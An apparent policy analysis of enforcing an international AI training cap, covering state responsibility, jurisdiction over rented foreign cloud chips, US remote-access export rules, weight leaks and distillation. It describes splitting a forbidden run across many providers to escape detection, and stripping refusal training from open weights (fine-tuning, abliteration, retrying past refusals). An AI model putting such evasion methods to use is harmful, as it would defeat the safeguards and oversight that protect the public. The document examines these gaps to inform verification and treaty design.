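The company with the forged papers used about twice the permitted compute in its seven-week run. Under the result wording, its country is in breach about three and a half weeks into the run, when the total passes the cap. Seizing the weights and prosecuting the directors would limit the damage but could not undo the breach. Under the conduct wording, the country is in breach only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as calling the company's supposed research partners. The company's act remains private under both wordings, and the state is responsible for its own failure, either to keep its guarantee or to take reasonable care.

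The table applies the two wordings to the four grades of government involvement.

| Government's part in the run | Is the run the state's act? | Breach under the conduct wording? | Breach under the result wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to prevent it despite reasonable effort | No | No | Yes |
| Negligent | No | Yes, if the missing step was a reasonable one to expect | Yes |
| Tolerated it | Not unless the state later adopts it | Yes | Yes |
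| Directed it | Yes if the state ordered it or carried it out; funding alone is not enough | Yes | Yes |

The wording also determines what another state would have to prove. Under the result wording, China would need to show only that a run above the cap took place in the United States. Under the conduct wording, it would also have to show what American officials failed to do, and the United States would hold most of the evidence. Whether it is wise to hold a government responsible for breaches it could not prevent is a separate policy question.

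Treaties seldom make clear whether a state must guarantee a result or only try to achieve it. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an opinion on states that sponsor private deep-sea mining companies and must "ensure" that those companies obey the rules. The chamber interpreted this as a duty to do the utmost rather than to guarantee compliance, so a state can meet it even if a company disobeys. It added that the required care rises with the risk of the activity and can change as knowledge improves.

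The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues words a party's duties in several ways. A party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction, "ensures" that large chip clusters are in declared facilities, and makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales that could create new ones. The training cap obliges a party "to not permit" forbidden runs. On a narrow reading, a government that was deceived by a company has not permitted the company's run. Read together with "prevents", the same clause could make the government responsible for every run above the cap. Negotiators would need to choose between these readings, because the duty to report and halt a run on discovering it does not settle the question. A government could perform that duty and still have broken the cap.

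### Treaties that reach private persons

Treaties can also require a state to make its own law binding on individuals and companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does this in three steps:

1. The state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything that the Convention forbids to states, and must make it a crime.
2. It must not permit such activity in any place under its control.
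3. It must extend its criminal law to forbidden acts by its nationals anywhere in the world, in conformity with international law.

The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, stresses national measures because its inspections cover private chemical companies as well as government sites. Each state must also set up or designate a national authority as its point of contact. The duty to legislate is separate from the ban on chemical weapons, so a country without the necessary criminal law is in breach even if none of its chemists makes a weapon.

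One clause of Hong Kong's bill to implement the Convention extended the ban to acts outside Hong Kong by permanent residents who are Chinese nationals, according to a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief. The Convention's requirement to cover acts abroad applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. An AI agreement with the same wording would oblige the United States to punish an American engineer who trained a forbidden model in another country, but not to punish an American company itself for doing so. An agreement meant to cover companies abroad would have to name them, and would raise questions about which country has jurisdiction.

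UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 imposes similar duties. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds all UN members without their individual consent, including those that have never joined the weapons treaties. States must not support private actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must also adopt and enforce effective laws against such activity, account for and physically protect sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. Whether a terrorist obtains a weapon does not by itself determine whether a state has breached these duties. How thoroughly governments have carried out Article VII and the resolution depends on their domestic capacity.

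A similar resolution on AI could apply to countries that refused to sign an agreement. China and the United States can each veto it, however, so it could add to a bargain between them but not replace one.

### What an injured state may do

A state responsible for a breach must end it if it is continuing and make reparation, and may have to offer assurances that it will not recur. For an oversized training run, this could mean stopping the run and deleting the weights, if nobody had copied them. Compensation would be harder to obtain. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ ordered no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the Srebrenica massacre by meeting its obligation.

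If the responsible state refuses to put matters right, an injured state may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally violate its own obligations to that state, but that the law excuses as a response to a wrong. China might, for instance, hold back goods that it owed the United States under a trade agreement. The Articles set several conditions:

- The aim must be to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it.
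- The injured state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must not involve force, and must stop once the other state has met its obligations.

Training an oversized model in return would fit these conditions poorly. It could not be fully undone, because the state's researchers would keep what they had learned even if the state deleted the weights. In a treaty with many members, the training would also violate the rights of those that had kept to the cap, and countermeasures excuse conduct only towards the state responsible for the breach. Under the law of treaties, a serious enough breach can also entitle other parties to suspend or end the agreement.

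Other states may take countermeasures only if the state itself has breached an obligation. If a cap creates only a duty of conduct and the government did everything reasonable, they have no right to countermeasures, even though a forbidden model now exists. They can still respond in unfriendly ways that break no obligation, such as refusing visas or stopping chip sales that no agreement requires, and can withdraw from the treaty if it allows this.

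An agreement can replace these general rules with its own procedure. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the party to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the Council would at first include only the United States and China, and would need consensus for any active decision, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. According to the commentary, other parties might also have to destroy a persistent violator's chips. They could not justify such an attack as a countermeasure, and would need another legal basis, such as Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

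### Incapacity as an excuse

A government can defend itself by saying it was unable to control a company mainly when it promised to try to prevent breaches, rather than to guarantee that none would occur. What due diligence requires depends on a state's means, so a poor country can satisfy it with fewer inspectors than a rich one. Once a state has failed to do what the treaty required, it can be excused only in limited circumstances.

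Under Article 3, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. If an American court held that the constitution protects the publication of model weights, the United States would still be responsible for breaking a treaty promise to prevent publication. The division of powers between central and regional governments is no excuse either. Tallberg counted Finland as unable to comply when the self-governing Åland Islands held the necessary powers, but the Articles attribute the acts and omissions of regional authorities to Finland.

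Article 23, on force majeure, excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. Difficulty and expense are not enough. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand, and France later agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific atoll for three years. It brought both home early, one of them for medical treatment. An arbitral tribunal rejected France's plea of force majeure in 1990 because compliance had not been absolutely impossible. A state would also find it hard to call a company's disobedience unforeseen, since a cap is meant to restrain companies that would prefer to exceed it. Nor can a state use the excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, as it arguably does when it guarantees a result. A government might have a good case if rebels had seized the province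 containing a data centre, but not if it had never paid its inspectors.

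## Jurisdiction over firms and nationals who train models on foreign cloud computers

The MIRI draft bars each party from permitting an oversized training run by any entity "within its jurisdiction". That phrase is easy to apply to a company that trains a model in its home country on its own chips. If the company rents chips abroad, several governments may have a legal claim over the run, and some will be unable to stop it.

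Suppose a company in state A (say, China) wants to train a model with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, which the draft bans. It sets up a subsidiary in state B (Singapore). The subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in a data centre in state C (Malaysia), and the chips belong to a cloud company from state D (the United States). Assume for now that all four states have joined the agreement.

### Who may make rules and who may enforce them

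International law distinguishes the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may regulate whatever happens on its territory, so C can make rules for the data centre and B for the subsidiary's office. A state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they act, so A can make rules for the parent company and any engineers who are A's citizens, B for the subsidiary, and D for the cloud company.

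A third basis for jurisdiction is harm at home caused by conduct abroad, which lawyers call effects jurisdiction. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people from the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, found that Turkey had not broken international law, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship. A state that suffered a cyberattack by a finished AI model could make a similar argument. The argument is weaker against a training run, because it has not yet harmed anyone.

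A's claim to jurisdiction is harder to defend when it covers a foreign subsidiary. In 1982 the United States extended its embargo on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign companies under American ownership. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, then refused to deliver an order of geophones, instruments used in the search for oil and gas. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, reasoning that a company set up in the Netherlands under Dutch law was Dutch. A would therefore have a stronger legal claim if it ordered the parent to control its subsidiary than if it ordered the subsidiary directly.

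Enforcement is much more strictly limited to a state's own territory. The *Lotus* judges also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A's police therefore cannot enter the data centre in C, even if A's law clearly forbids the training run.

| State | Link to the run | What its officials could find out | What they could do without foreign help |
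|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the parent company | The parent's plans, budget and staff | Fine or prosecute the parent and its directors |
| B | Home of the subsidiary | The rental contract and the payments | Freeze the subsidiary's accounts or close it down |
| C | Location of the chips | The number of chips, their power use and the operator's records | Enter the data centre and switch the chips off |
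| D | Home of the chips' owner | The owner's records of customers, chips and hours | Order the owner to close the account |

C and D could stop the run directly. A and B could only pressure the people behind it, and the chips might keep running until the prepaid rental ended. Governments can ask each other for legal help, but the run would last only about a month, and formal requests often take several.

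The words "within its jurisdiction" also leave unclear which of the four states has broken the agreement. If they refer to territory, only C has. If they include nationals, B has too, because of the subsidiary's training run. A can then argue that its own company trained nothing, and D that its company only rented out machines. Borrowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on nationals abroad would not fully solve this, since that rule does not cover companies. Negotiators would do better to specify what each kind of state must do.

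### A month of rented chips

An H100 that achieves about 40 percent of its top speed performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. (The table of training times earlier assumed 50 percent, so its times are slightly shorter.) The run then needs:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours

694,000 chip-hours ÷ 1,000 chips = 694 hours, or about 29 days

Rental prices vary with the market and the length of the contract. The run would cost around $1.4 million at $2 per chip per hour and $2.8 million at $4, while buying 1,000 H100s at the 2025 price would cost about $31 million. Renting therefore makes a forbidden run affordable for companies that could not buy the hardware, and it leaves them with no chips for an inspector to find afterwards.

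A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, since it bills for them, but it does not normally read the customer's code or data. A customer that wants to hide the size of a training run can divide the work among several providers.

| Arrangement | What each provider would see | Compute at each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1,000 chips for 29 days | 10^24 FLOP |
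| Ten providers, one after another | 1,000 chips for just under 3 days | 10^23 FLOP |
| Ten providers at once | 100 chips for 29 days | 10^23 FLOP |
| A hundred providers at once | 10 chips for 29 days | 10^22 FLOP |

Training a model with one provider after another is technically simple, since the customer only has to save the partly trained weights and copy them to the next provider. Using several providers at the same time is harder, because chips that train one model must keep exchanging results, and connections between data centres are much slower than the cabling inside one. The table leaves out the computing time that these slower connections would waste.

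If a developer split a banned training run equally among ten providers, each would see a job a tenth of that size, which would still need approval under the MIRI draft. With a hundred providers, each would see ten chips doing about as much work as the draft allows without a report. A hundred contracts would be awkward to manage and would leave many payment records, but no single provider could tell from its own records that anyone had broken the cap.

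### How American law came to cover rented chips

The United States has gone furthest in trying to control rented compute, although it aims to hold back China and other rivals rather than limit AI everywhere. It began restricting advanced chip exports to China in October 2022, but for four years it largely left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

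In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly address chips that a Chinese company would only rent, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2025 BIS told suppliers to treat training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a warning sign of possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

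On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would allow the agency to license remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It still needed the Senate's approval and had not become law when the agency acted in November.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips covered by American controls, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies if the data centre's customers are companies from Macau or the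 other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Subsidiaries count as well, so if A is China, the subsidiary in B is a restricted customer.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply even if the same operator keeps the chips in the same building, because a change to a forbidden use counts as a transfer. In the four-country example, the cloud company would need a licence once the subsidiary's rental passed the threshold, however long the chips had been in country C. Data centres that already supply such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

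The threshold uses the agency's measure of chip performance and is equivalent to 758 H100s by National Law Review's calculation, so a rental of 1,000 is covered. But the rule counts the capacity a customer can use, not the total work done with it. A restricted customer with 757 H100s would need no licence and could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. In a year it could do more than nine times that. An agreement that capped training runs in FLOP could use the American threshold only if it also limited how long a customer keeps the chips.

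The rule deals with some forms of splitting by adding together the capacity of "linked" data centres, whose networks let them share work and data as a single pool. Ten unrelated providers that each rent out 100 chips might not count as linked, even if the customer's own software connects them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also found it unclear whether a data centre must add up what it rents to separate restricted customers, which would matter if a parent company rented through several subsidiaries.

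The rule can apply to middlemen, such as a data centre customer that is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A chip supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale, so the supplier gains nothing by not asking. An exception for systems that only recommend products or content is harder to police, because the provider has to know what its customer is running.

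The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese subsidiary could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without needing a licence under it. An earlier know-your-customer rule, which the Commerce Department (2024) proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report transactions that they knew could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*). The identity checks would have extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the know-your-customer rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then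 President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

Opponents may also challenge the November rule in court. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and WilmerHale writes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that it is uncertain whether existing law authorises every part of the rule. Congress may settle the matter. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which contains remote-access provisions, to the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass the bill.

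### Chinese companies on rented chips

Rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, stay where the exporter said they would be, and Chinese companies rented them fairly openly. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of the growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

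Chinese companies were using Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds by 2023, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, a Russian report that draws on The Register. The report adds that Alibaba and Tencent could rent hardware abroad and resell access to customers in China. If Alibaba did this with American-owned hardware, the owner would know Alibaba's name but might not know which company was training the model.

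These accounts are good evidence that Chinese companies rented restricted chips on a large scale, but weaker evidence that the companies trained models on them. Patel gave an analyst's estimate, and neither account identifies a model or the compute used to train it. The companies may have used some of the chips to run recommendation systems or answer users' questions.

Much of this renting was probably lawful under American rules at the time, given the agency's published opinions, but the agency now says that some of it never was. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's position that the 2023 rule always covered exports to a data centre if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the compute. On that reading, ByteDance could rent a small share of a large Oracle site, but a supplier needed a licence to send chips to a Malaysian data centre that mainly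 served ByteDance. The agency has urged companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable.

If an AI agreement contained a similar gap, a company could train a very large model abroad without breaking any country's law. Other states might then accuse its home state of bad faith over conduct that the home state had no legal power to punish. The United States had experienced export lawyers, a strong motive and several years' notice, but it still did not write a rule on rented chips until 2026.

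### What the host countries can see

Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states would often be in C's position. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import records would help to build a register of chips, but power figures would do little to reveal a single customer, because 1,000 H100s and their cooling draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, about one two-thousandth of the capacity that Patel described.

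The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports to Washington every month. If the cloud company in the example is American, it can bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it still needs a licence to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese subsidiary. Only their own law can give officials in Singapore or Malaysia the power to enter a data centre and stop a customer's work.

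The United States agreed in May 2025 to allow large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the Emirates, though the rule's official summary names only five other countries.

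These controls depend mostly on who the customer is. An Emirati or American company could rent the same 1,000 chips in Malaysia and train the same model without crossing the new data-centre threshold, which applies only to customers from restricted countries. A country that wanted to enforce a cap on training would have to monitor everyone's large training runs, including those of companies from friendly countries.

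### Where to place the duty

An agreement could make the host state responsible for every large training run on its territory. The host has the clearest legal authority and can physically switch off the chips. But it knows about the customer only from the operator's records, and a country that competes for data-centre investment has a reason not to examine them closely. A duty on hosts would be more credible if international inspectors could check the records too.

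Cloud providers are better placed to notice a large run early because they bill by the chip and the hour, and they can close an account within minutes. But American business groups have opposed know-your-customer duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that such duties threaten privacy and speech, and that companies would struggle to tell dangerous cyber work from routine cyber work.

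Cato's objection is stronger against rules that make providers judge what a customer is doing than against a rule that counts chip-hours. A duty that began at 7,000 chip-hours, or about 10^22 FLOP, would not cover a customer running nine H100s for a month, and providers could apply it without reading anyone's code. The Chamber's doubts about effectiveness are harder to dismiss, because ten providers could each check the same customer properly and still miss the total. They would have to report to a common register under the name of the customer's ultimate parent company. The register's operator could then add up ten jobs of 69,400 chip-hours and find the forbidden run, unless the parent had hidden its ownership of the subsidiaries.

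Duties on the owners and sellers of chips mainly help establish where the chips are. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced in late 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its processors. The software could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a customer in China was using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. To detect a training run that exceeded a limit, it would also have to record how long the chips worked together and for whom.

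The customer's home state can require the parent company to report all the compute that its subsidiaries use anywhere in the world, much as companies combine their subsidiaries' accounts. Only the parent is certain to know the whole plan, so this duty addresses the splitting of a training run to stay under the cap better than any other. However, it depends on honest reporting by the company that wants to break the cap, and on enforcement by a government that might benefit from the model.

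Providers should probably carry the first duty, since they can detect and stop a run while it is under way. The register could then compare the home state's reports with the providers' figures. A company that under-reported would have to deceive its own government and hide its ownership of every subsidiary from the providers.

### A host outside the agreement

If C refuses to join, it breaks no promise by hosting the run, so the other states have no right to take countermeasures against it. Their inspectors also cannot enter without its consent. D can still order its cloud company to close the account, and A can still punish the parent company. If the chips belong to a company from C, D cannot do this, and the outcome depends on A, B and whatever pressure others can put on C.

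The supply of chips is the main source of pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Parties to an AI agreement could make the same threats against a host that stayed out. But making chip sales conditional everywhere is politically difficult. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

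The threat also works only on a country that needs more chips and cannot buy them elsewhere. China's Huawei also makes AI chips, so C might respond to an American embargo by buying from Huawei. An agreement that included both the United States and China could close off both sources. Even then, the chips already in C would keep working, and a single data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete the forbidden run in about three days. The parties would need to make inspection a condition of sale, because they would have much less to bargain with once the chips had arrived.

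## Leaked and openly released model weights

Inspectors enforcing a training cap can look for the chips in use, because even a run on rented hardware occupies about a thousand of them for a month. The finished weights are only a file, and once a copy is outside the developer's control, the government that promised to contain the model usually cannot recover it.

### Theft, leak, release and imitation

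A model's abilities can spread beyond its developer in four ways, which break different kinds of AI limit.

| Event | What happens | Does it break a training cap? | Does it break a limit on possession or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a foreign state | Spies or hackers copy the weights | No | Yes |
| Leak by an insider | An employee or trusted user passes the weights on | No | Yes |
| Open release | The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | No | Yes, if the limit covers publication |
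| Distillation | Another company trains its own model on the original's answers | Only if the new training run is too large | Usually not, because nobody takes the weights |

Suppose a company trains a model using 8 × 10^23 FLOP, with the approval the MIRI draft requires, and an engineer then posts the weights online. The country has followed every rule about training. But if the agreement also limits who may hold or publish such models, the engineer has defeated that limit within hours.

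A state that steals model weights commits a deliberate breach, while the victim company's government is at worst negligent. An insider's leak is the clearest case of involuntary breach. Open release is harder to excuse because companies usually announce it. A government could call that breach involuntary if the company defied a ban, or perhaps if a court struck the ban down.

### The LLaMA leak and later cases

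In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies had already spread. Within days, volunteers had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop. In July Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

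Meta had trained the largest LLaMA model on 2,048 chips for about three weeks. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have required approval for the run but not banned it. The leak is not known to have caused catastrophic harm. The case is good evidence that a leak is permanent, but it is of little use for judging how much damage a leak can do, because LLaMA was not a dangerous model by later standards.

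The French developer Mistral confirmed another leak in January 2024. Its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had passed on a compressed copy of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but cannot retrieve the file.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state, though a spy service that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Those secrets mainly concerned Google's chips and data centres, but the case shows that an insider can take valuable AI secrets out of a well-defended company.

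### Why a leak is permanent

Copying weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At half a byte per weight, a common compressed format, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes and would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in a little over three hours.

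The equipment needed to run a model depends on its size. A seven-billion-weight model in the same format fills about 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Kimi K3 would need at least 18 H100s to hold its weights in memory. Those chips would cost over $500,000 to buy, or $36 to $72 an hour to rent at the prices used earlier. Eighteen H100s are slightly more than the 16 the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities, so a strict chip register might catch some users of the very largest models, but it would miss anyone running a smaller one.

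Other checks on large data centres would also miss most users. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to verify rules on AI, but deliberately limit them to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this by training them further on examples of compliant answers. In 2023, *BadLlama*, by Pranav Gade and colleagues, reported removing the safety training from a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. Another technique, called abliteration, needs no retraining. The user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

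The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not need such methods to get past refusals by the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past this by trying again a few times. AISI notes that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

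### What is left of ceasing and restoring

A government that finds an illegal training run halfway through can switch off the chips, and the unfinished model will usually be weaker than the one the company wanted. Even a week after the run ends, the government may be able to seize the only copy of the model. Inspectors limited the damage this way in the earlier example of the company with forged papers. If one of the directors had taken a copy home on a drive, the raid would have recovered the company's files but left that copy outside the government's control.

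After a leak, the responsible state can prosecute whoever posted the weights and order websites to remove them. That may slow the spread, but people who already have copies keep them, including people in countries whose governments will not cooperate. The Articles on State Responsibility do not require a state to restore the earlier situation where that is materially impossible. The remaining remedies are compensation for damage the injured state can prove, and satisfaction, such as an apology or an admission of the breach.

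Neither does anything about the model itself. The government would help more by reporting the leak at once and giving other states the weights and test results, so that they could fix the software the model can attack. An agreement could require this within a set number of hours. Governments would find it hard to comply if developers feared that admitting a leak would ruin them, which should also be considered when deciding how severe an agreement's penalties should be.

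### A head start for later violators

A developer who starts from released weights does not have to repeat the computation used to train them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That is nearly six times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Training a similar model from scratch on 1,000 H100s, at 40 percent of their top speed, would take about five and a half months. On the same chips, someone who downloaded Kimi K2.5 could add 10^23 FLOP of further training, the most that the website version of the draft allows, in about three days.

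Much smaller amounts of computation can still change a model substantially. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 example exchanges, then trained LLaMA on these for three hours on eight chips. Even if the chips ran at top speed, the training used less than 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than 1/300 of the level at which the MIRI draft first requires approval.

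A training cap therefore restricts the creation of new models more effectively than the improvement of existing ones. Negotiators would have to set the limit on further training according to the best weights already in circulation, and might have to lower it after each serious leak. Each reduction would bring more small companies and individuals under the rule.

### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

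Distillation transfers a model's abilities without its weights. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Many companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually violates the competitor's terms of use.

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, Anthropic said resellers ran networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and disguised the copying by mixing it with unrelated requests. Anthropic said new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. It attributed the largest campaign, which involved over 13 million exchanges, to MiniMax. Anthropic also said DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers while training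 its own model.

The US government made the same accusation in a White House memo in April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that they had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reported that the agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate research technique but objected to its use to extract restricted capabilities.

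The advisory also judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own efforts (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

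Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the intelligence agencies serve one side of the dispute. But the commerce ministry defended distillation as normal practice, disputing whether the conduct was wrong more than whether it took place. Even if Beijing knew, it broke no AI limit by doing nothing, because no agreement forbade the practice. If an agreement did forbid it, knowing and doing nothing would move China from an involuntary breach towards a tolerated one.

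Observers also disagree about how much the copying helped. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presented this result as support for the distillation charge, plausibly because a copier can learn only from the answers it receives, and American companies block many hacking requests. But a weak result in one field could have other causes.

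Distillation matters for an AI limit mainly because the copying company may stay well below a training cap and still gain abilities that the original developer needed far more compute to develop. Only the original developer's own government can make it check its customers, so both that government and the copying company's would have something to enforce.

### How long a limit on release would hold

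Epoch AI has measured how quickly open-weight models catch up, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one rather than come statistically close. The average gap in score was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

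The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

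On hacking alone, AISI found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI's gap narrowed while Epoch's widened slightly, but the two measure different abilities, so neither is enough to establish the overall trend. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

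Based on these figures, if the United States made its own companies withhold their strongest models while developers elsewhere kept publishing theirs, comparable abilities would probably be public within four to eight months. Defenders could use that time to repair software, as AISI recommends.

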